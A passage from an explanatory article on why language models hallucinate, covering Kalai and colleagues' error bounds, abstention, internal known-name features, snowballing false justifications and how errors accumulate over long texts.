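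The experiment supports this explanation only indirectly. In every setting, models erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which is the opposite of what a simple preference for famous names would produce. With more reasoning, for example, GPT-5.2 was wrong 8.2% of the time when the wrong scientist was more famous and 13.5% of the time otherwise. Hu and colleagues suggest that the relevant associations are between a scientist and a particular award, institution or field. They couldn't measure how often these associations occur in the pretraining data, which the developers haven't published.

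Another test used 500 everyday choices in which the prompt contains the deciding information. It was motivated by the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, presumably because text about short distances usually does, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On the 500 questions, Gemini was wrong 3.6% of the time, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. As in the test with pairs of scientists, the models had already been post-trained, so the results don't measure how often base models make this kind of error.

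### Encrypted messages, reversed facts and copied falsehoods

Some answers follow from the data but would take too much computation to find. Kalai and colleagues use the example of encrypted messages. The training data consist of questions such as "What is the decryption of h?", each with the right message, but the secret key isn't in the data. Enough pairs of encrypted and plain messages usually determine the key in principle, but with a secure system no practical program can work it out. Nor can it tell a correct pair from an incorrect one much better than chance. If the model's misclassification rate is above (1 − β)/2, where β is the advantage over guessing, then

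err ≥ 1 − β − 2/(|M| − 1) − δ

where |M| is the number of possible messages. With a million messages and β = 0.01, a calibrated model gives the wrong message about 99% of the time. It could say "I don't know" instead, but the training text in this example always gives the message, so abstaining would make δ large.

Models can also learn a fact in one direction only, a failure known as the reversal curse. Training on "Ana's birthday is 3 July" makes a model more likely to produce the date after the name, but not necessarily the name after the date. The model could then give Ana's birthday correctly and still invent a name when a user asks which member of Ana's family was born on 3 July. The singleton rate doesn't capture this failure, because both orderings state the same fact.

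False statements in the training data cause a different kind of error, since the model has learned exactly what the text contains. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that models reproduce such errors but don't analyze them formally, because the cause is obvious. Repetition makes these errors worse, because a model easily learns a misconception that appears in thousands of documents, just as it easily learns an often-repeated fact such as Einstein's birthday.

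### What scale, better data and reasoning can fix

Larger models can store more facts, and they seem to learn more from each occurrence. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, one occurrence of a passage raised the probability of the right answer more in the model with 7 billion parameters than in the one with 1 billion. Training a model for longer beforehand did not increase this gain. On trivia questions with more than 100,000 relevant training documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as a version with 560 million parameters.

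Scale helps much less with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models and estimated that competitive accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents would require about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) parameters. Their trend line fitted the data well, but it extends to models thousands of times larger than any they tested and assumes the training methods of 2022, so it's a poor guide to current models. Scale also doesn't reduce a trigram model's errors or help a model break secure encryption. It may even increase errors that come from false training text, because a model that fits the text better reproduces the popular misconceptions in it more closely.

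Better data can help with rare facts if it makes them appear more often. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization* suggests repeating rare facts more often, and the results on forgetting suggest varying the wording. Stating facts in both directions should reduce reversal errors, and removing falsehoods prevents the model from copying them. Simply collecting more text is less promising. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora from different sources and found that the same trivia facts were common or rare in all of them, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. If there is a learnability threshold, doubling a corpus without changing its mix wouldn't help with the rarest facts, because the intervals between their occurrences would stay the same. Chang and colleagues are more optimistic because they expect larger, more diverse corpora to have a more even mix.

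Step-by-step reasoning helps when the model has the information it needs and must combine it, as in counting letters, but it can't supply a birthday that the model never stored. The scientist questions show this difference for two of the four models. With more reasoning, Claude's error rate fell by 86% on questions where both separate answers were right, but by only 27% on the rest. For DeepSeek, the reductions were 82% and 32%. The comparison is rough, because reasoning also changed which separate questions the models answered correctly. GPT-5.2 improved only slightly, and Gemini did slightly worse, so more reasoning doesn't reliably stop a model from following the wrong association.

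## How classification errors reach the answer to a prompt

A model that writes without a prompt can avoid errors by writing only about people whose birthdays it has learned. A chatbot can't do this, because its users choose the questions and it must either answer each one or abstain. Kalai and colleagues therefore extend the link between err and err_iiv to models that respond to prompts.

### The bound with prompts

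As before, μ(c) is the probability of prompt c, and V_c and E_c are its valid responses and errors. The training distribution gives response r the probability p(r | c), and the model gives it p̂(r | c). Both face the same prompts, so the generative error rate is

err = Σ μ(c) × p̂(r | c), summed over all prompts c and all errors r in E_c

The Is-It-Valid problem now consists of pairs of a prompt and a response. On heads, the tester draws a pair from the training distribution. On tails, the tester draws a prompt from μ and picks one of its errors, with every error in E_c equally likely. The classifier labels a response valid if p̂(r | c) is greater than 1/min|E_c|, where min|E_c| is the smallest number of errors for any prompt. The theorem then reads

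err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ

where max|V_c| is the largest number of valid responses for any prompt. The theorem without prompts is the special case in which the only prompt is an empty one.

The proof again splits the responses at the threshold. Each error above it adds μ(c)/(2|E_c|) to err_iiv and more than μ(c)/min|E_c| to err. Because |E_c| is at least min|E_c|, the contribution to err is still at least twice as large. Below the threshold, each prompt has at most max|V_c| valid responses, each with a probability of at most 1/min|E_c|. Together they account for at most max|V_c|/min|E_c| of the model's output probability for that prompt. The same bound therefore holds for the average over prompts, and it replaces |V|/|E|.

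The calibration gap δ adds up the differences over all prompts before taking the absolute value. If a model puts 20 percentage points too much of its output above the threshold on half of the prompts and 20 points too little on the other half, δ is zero. A model with a small δ can therefore still be miscalibrated on particular kinds of questions.

### Prompts that weaken the bound

As in the setting without prompts, the bound is uninformative for true/false questions and for requests with many acceptable answers, such as "Suggest a name for a black cat". Such prompts can now also make the bound uninformative for all the others, because the ratio combines the largest V_c with the smallest E_c, even if they belong to different prompts. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 prompts ask for a birthday and one is a true/false question, and "I don't know" is a valid response to all of them. The largest V_c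 then has two responses and the smallest E_c has one, so the theorem subtracts 2 and guarantees nothing, even though adding the true/false question doesn't change the model's errors on the 999 birthdays.

Giving each prompt its own threshold, 1/|E_c|, fixes this. Both steps of the proof still work, and the theorem then subtracts the average of |V_c|/|E_c| over the prompts instead of the worst combination. In the example, this average is 0.999 × 2/364 + 0.001 × 2, or about 0.007. The tester has to measure err_iiv and δ at the new thresholds as well. With this change, a few true/false questions among the birthday questions have little effect on the bound, but it doesn't help with a test made up entirely of true/false questions.

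### Questions with a single right answer

For such tests, Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem. It assumes that each question has exactly one valid response, so abstaining is not allowed. If C is the smallest number of choices for any question, then

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt(G)

As in the trigram example, opt(G) is the lowest misclassification rate that any classifier based on a given type of model can reach.

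The proof picks the threshold t at random between 0 and 1. A response with a probability of 0.3 then passes with probability 0.3. The classifier rejects the right answer with probability 1 − p̂(right answer | c), which is also the probability that the model answers the question wrongly. Averaged over all questions, the expected miss rate is therefore exactly err. Each question has at least C − 1 wrong answers, which share the model's probability of error, so the expected false-alarm rate is at most err/(C − 1). The misclassification rate is the average of the two:

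expected err_iiv ≤ ½ × [err + err/(C − 1)] = err × C/(2(C − 1))

At least one threshold has a misclassification rate no higher than this average, and opt(G) can't be higher than the rate at that threshold. Rearranging gives the theorem.

The theorem has no δ because all the probability that the model doesn't give to the right answer must go to errors. Its bound also weakens less on mixed tests. Adding one true/false question to a test on birthdays lowers C from 365 to 2, but this only halves the bound. If opt(G) is 1/2, the minimum error rate is 50% with two choices, 75% with four and 99.7% with 365, the same as for random guessing.

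For a large transformer, however, opt(G) may be close to zero, because the model might answer every question in the test correctly with some setting of its parameters, even if training would never find that setting. The preprint's proof gives a stronger result that avoids this problem, with opt(G) replaced by the trained model's own misclassification rate at its best threshold. The theorem fails if "I don't know" also counts as valid, since a model that always abstains then makes no errors, whatever the value of opt(G).

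### Sampling or choosing the likeliest response

The theorems concern sampled responses. A program can instead always output the most likely response, which makes a very large difference in the toy model of arbitrary facts.

Suppose the training text answers 90% of birthday questions and abstains on the other 10%, and someone asks for a birthday that it doesn't contain. The calibrated model that Kalai and colleagues use for their upper bound gives "I don't know" a probability of 10% and spreads the remaining 90% evenly over 365 dates, which leaves about 0.25% for each. A sampled response is therefore wrong with probability

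0.9 × 364/365 ≈ 89.8%

The bound is very close to this. If all the questions are of this kind, 2 × err_iiv is 0.9 and δ is 0, so the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 0.9 − 2/364, or 89.5%.

If the program instead always outputs the most likely response, it answers "I don't know" whenever the birthday is missing from the training data, because that response is about 40 times as likely as any single date. When the training data contain the birthday, the program gives the right date, which has a probability of 90%. The new rule therefore removes every error without further training. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the rule produces a new distribution of responses, whose δ on missing birthdays is 0.9.

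This result was derived in the toy model, not measured on a real one. It would hold there even if only 0.3% of the training responses were abstentions, but the toy model has only one wording for "I don't know". If the text contained 50 equally common wordings, each would have a probability of 0.2%, and any date would be more likely than any of them. Several wordings for each date would have the opposite effect, so the outcome depends on how many wordings each kind of response is split across.

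Programs usually choose the most likely token at each step rather than the most likely complete response. If answers start with the month, the probabilities of all the July dates add up to 7.6% for "July" as the first word. "I don't know" is still more likely, at 10%, but "July" would be more likely if abstentions made up less than about 8% of the training responses. If answers are full sentences that start with the person's name, the name has a 90% probability of being the first word, so the program chooses it and later has to produce a date.

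Abstentions are also scarce in real text, because people seldom write down that they don't know something, such as a stranger's birthday. A model may not learn to use the abstentions it does see. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a language model for Classical Chinese whose internal probabilities reflected uncertainty but whose text never spontaneously expressed it. The model had learned expressions of doubt from its training text as surface patterns. This is only one model, trained on an unusual kind of text, but it suggests that a base model may write "I don't know" where the phrase fits the style rather than where the model lacks the answer.

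The toy model also spreads its guesses evenly, but the small models that Zucchet and colleagues trained on biographies made confident mistakes about unfamiliar people. If a model's most likely response is a wrong date with a probability of 20%, always choosing the most likely response produces that date every time.

### Prompts unlike the training data

The inequality holds for any distribution of prompts, including the questions users ask. But pretraining lowers the loss only on prompts like those in the training text, so it gives no reason to expect a small δ on unfamiliar prompts. On those, a model may abstain more often or answer more confidently than a calibrated model would.

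In the opening example of the Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots in November 2025 what the obscure acronym PGGB stands for. ChatGPT proposed "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a closed-end investment fund, "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained or asked for context. The prompt alone was enough to rule out Claude's answer, because the fund's name doesn't fit the letters. If someone has just made up an acronym, every expansion is an error, and only an abstention or a correction is valid.

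Three answers to one question can't provide an error rate. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, offer a larger test of unanswerable questions. They gave ten instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, questions from three collections:

- KUQ, which contains general questions with no definite answer;
- SQuAD 2.0, in which the accompanying passage doesn't contain the answer to some of the questions;
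- MuSiQue, whose questions require several documents, one of which is sometimes missing.

On average, the models favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. The figure ranged from 11% for a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters to 41% for a Gemma model with 4 billion. Nguyen and colleagues don't report a separate figure for questions with false premises, such as why an event happened when it never did. They cite large evaluations in which frontier models also failed to abstain reliably on such questions and neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably solved the problem.

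All ten models generated the likeliest token at every step. In the toy model, that would have led to abstaining every time, but these models still answered 27% of the unanswerable questions. They had also gone through post-training, which usually includes training to abstain, so this figure isn't an estimate for base models.

Unlike an unanswerable question, a trick question gives all the information needed for a correct answer. In one of the 500 everyday choices that Hu and colleagues wrote, a user has a message for a colleague who is running the projected captions at a live performance. The user can walk up and speak or use the show's chat, and the tested model chose walking up. At least one of the four models failed on 42.2% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 53%, so the errors overlapped more than expected by chance. Some questions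 seem to be hard for all four models, which fits the view that they learned similar associations from similar text.

Some types of question were also much harder than others. At least one model failed on 59% of the questions about bringing equipment to a practical test, such as towing a trailer to a brake check, but on only 12% of those about attached labels. Hu and colleagues caution that they didn't design these groups for comparison.

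As another example of a prompt that may be unlike the training data, the preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. But this riddle is old and widely known, so if a model gets it wrong, a strong association between lead and weight is at least as likely to be the cause as a lack of similar training text.

### Signals for known and unknown names

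Models abstain more often on questions they would get wrong. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 63.2%. They then told the model that only correct answers earn credit, so it should guess if unsure. Abstentions fell to 1.5%, while right answers rose to 21.8% and wrong ones to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers the model gave without the instruction. The comparison is rough, because the instruction may also have changed some of the original answers. Still, the model had clearly abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong, so something inside it must distinguish these questions from the rest.

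Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for that distinction in Google's Gemma 2 models. They collected the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs and asked the models for facts about each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any time.

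Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types of name. The features that best separated the two were in the middle layers of the network. In the smaller model (2 billion parameters), one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The same pair separated the film *12 Angry Men* from the invented *20 Angry Men*. The features also worked as expected on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B.

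To test whether these features affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues changed their strength in the instruction-tuned version of the model. When they raised the unknown-name feature, the smaller Gemma model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even one about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when the researchers raised the known-name feature. They also raised random features for comparison.

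The evidence is stronger for refusals than for fabrication. Over the whole test, increasing the known-name feature's activation reduced refusals only slightly, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. The interventions were also about twice the size of the model's normal activity in those layers. They show that the features can affect answers, but they don't measure how often a feature that activates wrongly without intervention leads to an invented answer.

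Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. When the model recognises a name, later heads retrieve facts connected with it, and the unknown-name feature suppresses these heads. Because the autoencoders were trained on the base model, the distinction between known and unknown names must exist before post-training. Post-training apparently teaches the model to use that distinction for refusals. This is compatible with the results on the Classical Chinese model, whose internal uncertainty didn't affect its wording.

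In 2025, Anthropic found a related arrangement in Claude, in which a circuit for declining to answer is active by default and features for known names switch it off. Its researchers suggested that many hallucinations occur when those features switch the circuit off by mistake. This could happen when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact in question. A possible example comes from the preprint by Kalai and colleagues, which reports that three chatbots each gave a different wrong title for Adam Kalai's dissertation, and two also named the wrong university. Nobody examined the internal activity of those models, so the errors may have had another cause.

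Nguyen and colleagues studied the choice between answering and abstaining by comparing two token scores just before the first word of the response. One was the score of the most likely token that starts an abstention, and the other was the score of the most likely other token. The higher score correctly predicted whether the model would answer in 97.6% of cases. The difference between the scores was also related to whether the question had an answer. In random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the difference favoured answering more strongly for the answerable question about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance.

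They then identified the components that most affect this choice, typically about 5% of the attention heads and other processing blocks. Components in earlier layers make an answer more likely, and those in later layers make it less likely, but often not by enough to prevent it. Amplifying the later components hardly reduced the number of unanswerable questions that the models answered, even at 1,000 times their normal strength. But when Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate classifier on the activity of all these components, it chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did. It also worked on collections of questions that it hadn't trained on. The models therefore contain information about unanswerable questions that they don't fully use. This result applies to questions that nobody could answer from the material provided,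 not to questions about facts missing from the training data.

A signal for known names does not help with the scientist questions, where the model chooses between two real people whose names are both familiar. The model is often highly confident in its wrong answers. Hu and colleagues tested six methods that try to detect such errors in Llama 3.1 8B from its internal activity or uncertainty. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the methods scored between 0.53 and 0.66. A method that compared the answers with full profiles of both scientists scored 0.99, but it had access to outside evidence.

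### How these signals differ from the theorem's classifier

The classifier in the theorem is a mathematical construction that takes a prompt and a complete response and compares p̂(r | c) with a threshold. Every language model has one, whatever happens inside the network, and it doesn't influence what the model writes. A known-name signal, by contrast, is something a particular model learned. It is active before the response begins, and changing it changes p̂.

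For an unfamiliar person, the signal is the same for all 365 dates, so it can't distinguish the right date from a wrong one. Used as a classifier on the Is-It-Valid problem, it would do no better than chance, but it can identify the questions on which the model should abstain.

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) uses the word "misclassification" for failure at this second task, which it says occurs when a system treats a weakly supported text as fit to be an answer. The paper argues that instructions to refuse will be unreliable if the model's self-assessment is part of the failure, and it recommends an external check on whether to release the answer. A model with low err_iiv can still fail at this task, for example by answering a question it could have recognised as unanswerable, and a model with high err_iiv can succeed by abstaining on every birthday it hasn't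 learned.

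## How one error leads to others in longer text

If a text makes 100 claims and each has an independent 1% chance of being false, the probability that it contains at least one falsehood is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A text with even one falsehood belongs to the error set E, so the error rate err is higher for longer texts even if a model is equally accurate on every claim.

Errors in real text aren't independent, partly because several can have the same cause. A model that has learned nothing about a person will probably get most of that person's biography wrong, while its biography of a celebrity may be entirely correct. In the extreme case, a 1% error rate per claim means that 1% of texts contain only false claims and the other 99% contain none.

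A false claim can also cause others. Suppose that in a text of 100 claims, each claim has a 1% chance of being false while everything before it is true, but every claim after the first false one is also false. The chance that the text contains at least one false claim, err, is still 63%, but the average number of false claims is 37, compared with 1 if errors were independent. If a model instead corrects a false claim two sentences later, the text still counts toward err, but the reader ends up with the right information.

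### Exposure bias

In pretraining, a model predicts each token from earlier tokens that people wrote, but when it generates text, it predicts from earlier tokens that it produced itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

The mismatch matters most after a false statement. Suppose a text begins "No, 9677 is not a prime number", although 9677 is prime. An error-free corpus contains no text that starts this way, so the cross-entropy loss doesn't depend on what the model predicts after such a start. The model can only generalise from true texts, where a factorisation such as 5 × 1935 often follows "No, 9675 is not a prime number". If it continues the false sentence in the same way, it has to give a false factorisation of 9677.

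Studies of older models disagreed about how much harm exposure bias does. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that it lowered the quality of generated text only to a limited extent, and that the effect didn't grow with the length of the preceding text. Models often recovered from a bad beginning. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) found that errors accumulated and made the text worse. It also explained why perplexity, a standard measure based on cross-entropy loss, doesn't capture this accumulation.

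### How error can grow with length

Theorists study the problem as a case of imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert from recordings of the expert's actions. The expert might be a human driver, whose actions are movements of the wheel. For a language model, the expert is the source of the training text, and each token is an action.

In the classical analysis, from 2010, the program departs from the expert's choice with probability e at each step, measured in situations from the recordings. Over n steps, the chance that it departs at least once is at most e × n. A car that has left the road is in a situation that the recordings don't cover, so the program may get every remaining step wrong, up to n of them. The expected number of wrong steps can therefore grow with e × n², and doubling the length can quadruple it. If a single wrong action does little harm once the expert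 takes over, training methods in which the expert corrects the program's own attempts can reduce this growth to e × n.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that such corrections aren't always necessary. Their program minimises the logarithmic loss, as pretraining does, and uses the same parameters at every step. They assume that some setting of these parameters reproduces the expert exactly. If each text gets a single score, such as 1 for valid and 0 for an error, the amount of data needed for a given average score doesn't depend on the length of the texts. If each step is scored separately, the loss in score can still grow with length, even quadratically if the expert chooses at random among several good actions, as writers do, and mistakes aren't recoverable. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the program didn't perform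 worse on longer tasks. Simplified tests on language generation gave largely the same result, though Foster and colleagues call it more nuanced.

Real models probably can't reproduce the distribution of human text exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens then. They compare distributions over whole texts with the squared Hellinger distance:

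D² = Σₓ (√p(x) − √p̂(x))²

If the training text contains no errors, err can't exceed D. When one of M candidate models equals p, training on N documents gives, with probability 1 − γ,

D² ≤ 2 ln(M/γ) / N

Document length doesn't appear in this bound. The bound is also compatible with the results on missing facts. If each of m people could have any of 365 birthdays, M is at least 365ᵐ, and the bound becomes small only when the corpus has far more than 12 documents per person.

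If none of the candidates equals p, the error from next-token training can grow with the length of the text. Rohatgi and colleagues give cases in which the best candidate has a squared distance of ε² from p, but next-token training picks one whose squared distance is on the order of ε² × n. Ignoring constant factors, if the best candidate's squared distance is 0.0001, the chosen one's could be 0.1 for texts of 1,000 tokens. They prove that no method that adds up losses for single tokens can avoid this growth in general. Comparing the probabilities of whole texts can avoid it, but takes an impractical amount of computation.

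Rohatgi and colleagues point out a weakness in the general proof. In its example, the best candidate's squared distance from p is only 2⁻ⁿ, which would be negligible in practice even after multiplication by n. Their result for the usual logarithmic loss doesn't have this problem, but neither result measures how much a large transformer's errors grow with length.

### False justifications for a wrong answer

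Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, introduced the term snowballing for false claims that a model produces to fit an earlier one. They tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, where the answer was always yes;
- whether any US senator both represented a given state and attended a given college, where the answer was always no;
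- whether a series of flights connects two cities, given a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, where the answer was always no.

"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tests GPT-4 and ChatGPT on questions that a transformer probably can't answer in one step. Checking whether a number is prime or whether two cities are connected takes a sequence of operations, and theoretical results suggest that the computation behind a single token isn't enough for large cases. Yet GPT-4 began its answer with "Yes" or "No" 95.7% of the time, and ChatGPT 98.4% of the time. Whenever the answer was wrong, the model then justified it. For instance, GPT-4 wrongly called 9677 composite and gave the factorisation 13 × 745.

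Zhang and colleagues then extracted the false claim from each justification and asked the same model about it in a new session. GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

| Model | Questions | Wrong answers | False justifications the model identified separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Primes | 67.8% | 36.9% |
| ChatGPT | Senators | 30.6% | 68.6% |
| ChatGPT | Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% |
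| GPT-4 | Primes | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4 | Senators | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4 | Flights | 88.4% | 94.3% |

Across the three sets, ChatGPT identified an average of 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. ChatGPT's rate varied widely between sets, and it caught only about a third of its false factorisations. The paper's figure for ChatGPT on senators doesn't match the count printed beside it, 98 of 153, which is 64.1%.

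These errors differ from a wrong guess about a stranger's birthday because the model can classify the false claim correctly when asked about it separately. The theorem still applies because its classifier evaluates complete responses to the original question, and the model misclassifies the response by giving a high probability to the wrong answer and its false justification. More data about factors wouldn't necessarily prevent such an error, but checking the claim in a separate session might catch it.

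The high error rates are weak evidence of the models' general ability, because every question in a set had the same correct answer. A model that leaned towards "no" would do badly on primes and well on senators. The second stage has the same problem, since every justification tested contained a falsehood. The percentages therefore don't show how often the models would also have rejected true claims.

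Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question reduced the average error rate to 9.4% for ChatGPT and 3.9% for GPT-4. Both models then answered every senator question correctly. But a false step in the reasoning could still lead to others. When asked separately, GPT-4 identified the false claims behind 55 of its 58 remaining wrong answers. Sampling with more randomness hardly changed the results.

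### Errors planted in a model's earlier output

Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the earlier error on its own, so their main experiment can't show how much it contributed. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did vary it on its own in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a very simple task. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning.

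Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on keeping a running total over many turns, without step-by-step reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half the runs to contain a mistake. Accuracy on single turns also fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the drop wasn't just due to wrong totals carrying over.

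To find out why accuracy falls over many turns, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so context length alone accounted for some of the drop. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Larger models lost less accuracy to context length, and non-reasoning models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect after 100 correct turns. Planted errors still made these models less accurate.

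Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text will follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) proposes a similar explanation for multiplication, where models predicted the last digit of a product better when the prompt contained the correct earlier digits.

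Even a weak effect of this kind can become large over a long text. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes it with a simple approximation, in which a step's failure probability is a base rate q plus c times the sum of all earlier failure probabilities. The failure probability at step t is then

q × (1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

With q = 1% and c = 0.02, the error probability reaches 7% at step 100. The paper doesn't fit these values to data, and the formula fails once it gives probabilities above 1. But *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors on repetitive tasks accumulated faster than independence predicts. Accuracy typically collapsed after 10 to 300 items, well before the text reached the models' length limits.

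### Whether reasoning stops the effect

In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, reasoning models resisted planted errors. The accuracy of Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that they were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations. Another is that the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn started afresh. The models' reasoning also didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

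Gemma 3 models with no special training in step-by-step reasoning still did worse after planted errors, even when they wrote out their steps. Telling models to recheck earlier work had mixed results, partly because the checks themselves contained mistakes. Showing the model only the most recent turns helped, but this works only on tasks that don't depend on older text.

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) planted a wrong first step in the reasoning of several open models as they solved mathematics problems. Accuracy typically fell by 3.7% to 11.4%, although Qwen3-235B-A22B was unaffected. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) also planted errors in the reasoning of models, which ranged from 7 to 671 billion parameters. Only DeepSeek-R1 avoided a meaningful loss of accuracy. But all the models corrected some of the errors, including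 those without special training in reasoning.

A text can reach a correct final answer and still contain an error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in solutions to school mathematics problems. Models from the R1 family reached the right answer while leaving the error in place in 55% to 78% of cases, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. But Qwen3-4B openly backtracked and recovered in 42.7% of cases, and in 81.9% on a second set of problems. If the whole response counts as the text, a solution with an uncorrected false step belongs in E even if its final answer is right.

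*PHRBench* (2026) tested how 18 models handle false premises in the prompt. Its 460 questions cover chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming, and each comes with one true premise to add to the prompt and several false ones, 3,900 in all. Accuracy was on average 7.7 percentage points lower with the false premises than with the true ones. GPT-5.2 dropped the most, from 61.6% to 44.7%. For eleven of the models, fewer than 10% of responses both corrected the false premise and reached the right answer.

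Larger Qwen2.5 models openly corrected errors more often, from 8% of responses for the smallest model to 26% for the largest. But the largest model also lost more accuracy than the smallest, 8.0 points compared with 4.0, which *PHRBench* calls a "strong-model trap". Part of this pattern arises because the largest model had more correct answers to lose, and both models lost about 15% of theirs. Among the Qwen3 models, however, the proportional loss did grow with size, from 5% to 19%. The most harmful additions misreported the conditions of the task, and a model that accepts such conditions from a user may simply be following the prompt.

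How well a model recovers from planted errors may also be a poor guide to how well it recovers from its own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models on examples with planted mistakes and found that this didn't teach them to correct their own mistakes, even when the planted ones covered a wide range of plausible errors.

An error can also become harder to detect as it passes from one model to another. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed planted falsehoods through a four-stage pipeline that turned raw facts into an edited report. GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 21.1 percentage points between the first stage and the last, as statements that were easy to check became part of broader conclusions.

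### Whether accuracy must fall exponentially

In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that generating text one token at a time has a fundamental flaw. If each token independently has a probability e of being wrong, the chance that n tokens are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.1%, this is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000.

The argument holds even if errors aren't independent, as long as the chance of an error never drops below e while everything so far is correct. But token-by-token generation doesn't guarantee such a minimum, since a model that matches an error-free p never errs at any length. The argument also assumes that errors are permanent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states this assumption explicitly in its analysis of how quality declines with length. The assumption is reasonable for judging whether a text contains any falsehood,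 but the experiments on planted errors show that it often fails for final answers.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) replies that errors are concentrated in a small share of key tokens. If only 50 of 1,000 tokens could go wrong, each with a probability of 0.1%, the whole text would be correct 95% of the time, compared with 37% if all 1,000 could. Accuracy declines more slowly in this case, but it still falls exponentially with the number of key tokens.

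By the same formula, a small gain in accuracy per step lets a model complete many more steps. Sinha and colleagues calculate that a model has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(1 − e) steps without error, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. They also measured how many numbers reasoning models could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. With a constant error rate of 1% per step, a model would complete 2,176 steps without error about three times in 10 billion attempts. GPT-5's result implies a rate of about 0.01%. These were 2025 models, so current ones may do better. However, the task was easy in one respect, because a list of numbers can be added in separate parts instead of one after another.

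Evidence from realistic work comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on tasks, mainly in software, and records how long people need for them. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of human working time that a task requires. Its success rate would then halve with every additional stretch of a certain length. In 2026 he withdrew this hypothesis, because the data fitted better if the risk of failure declined during a task. One analysis used the curve

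S(t) = exp[−(t/s)^κ]

where S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t, s is a time scale and κ = 1 gives the constant risk. For the best models, κ was between 0.6 and 0.9. On a task ten times as long as one that a model completes half of the time, a constant risk predicts a success rate of 0.1%, while these values predict between 0.4% and 6%.

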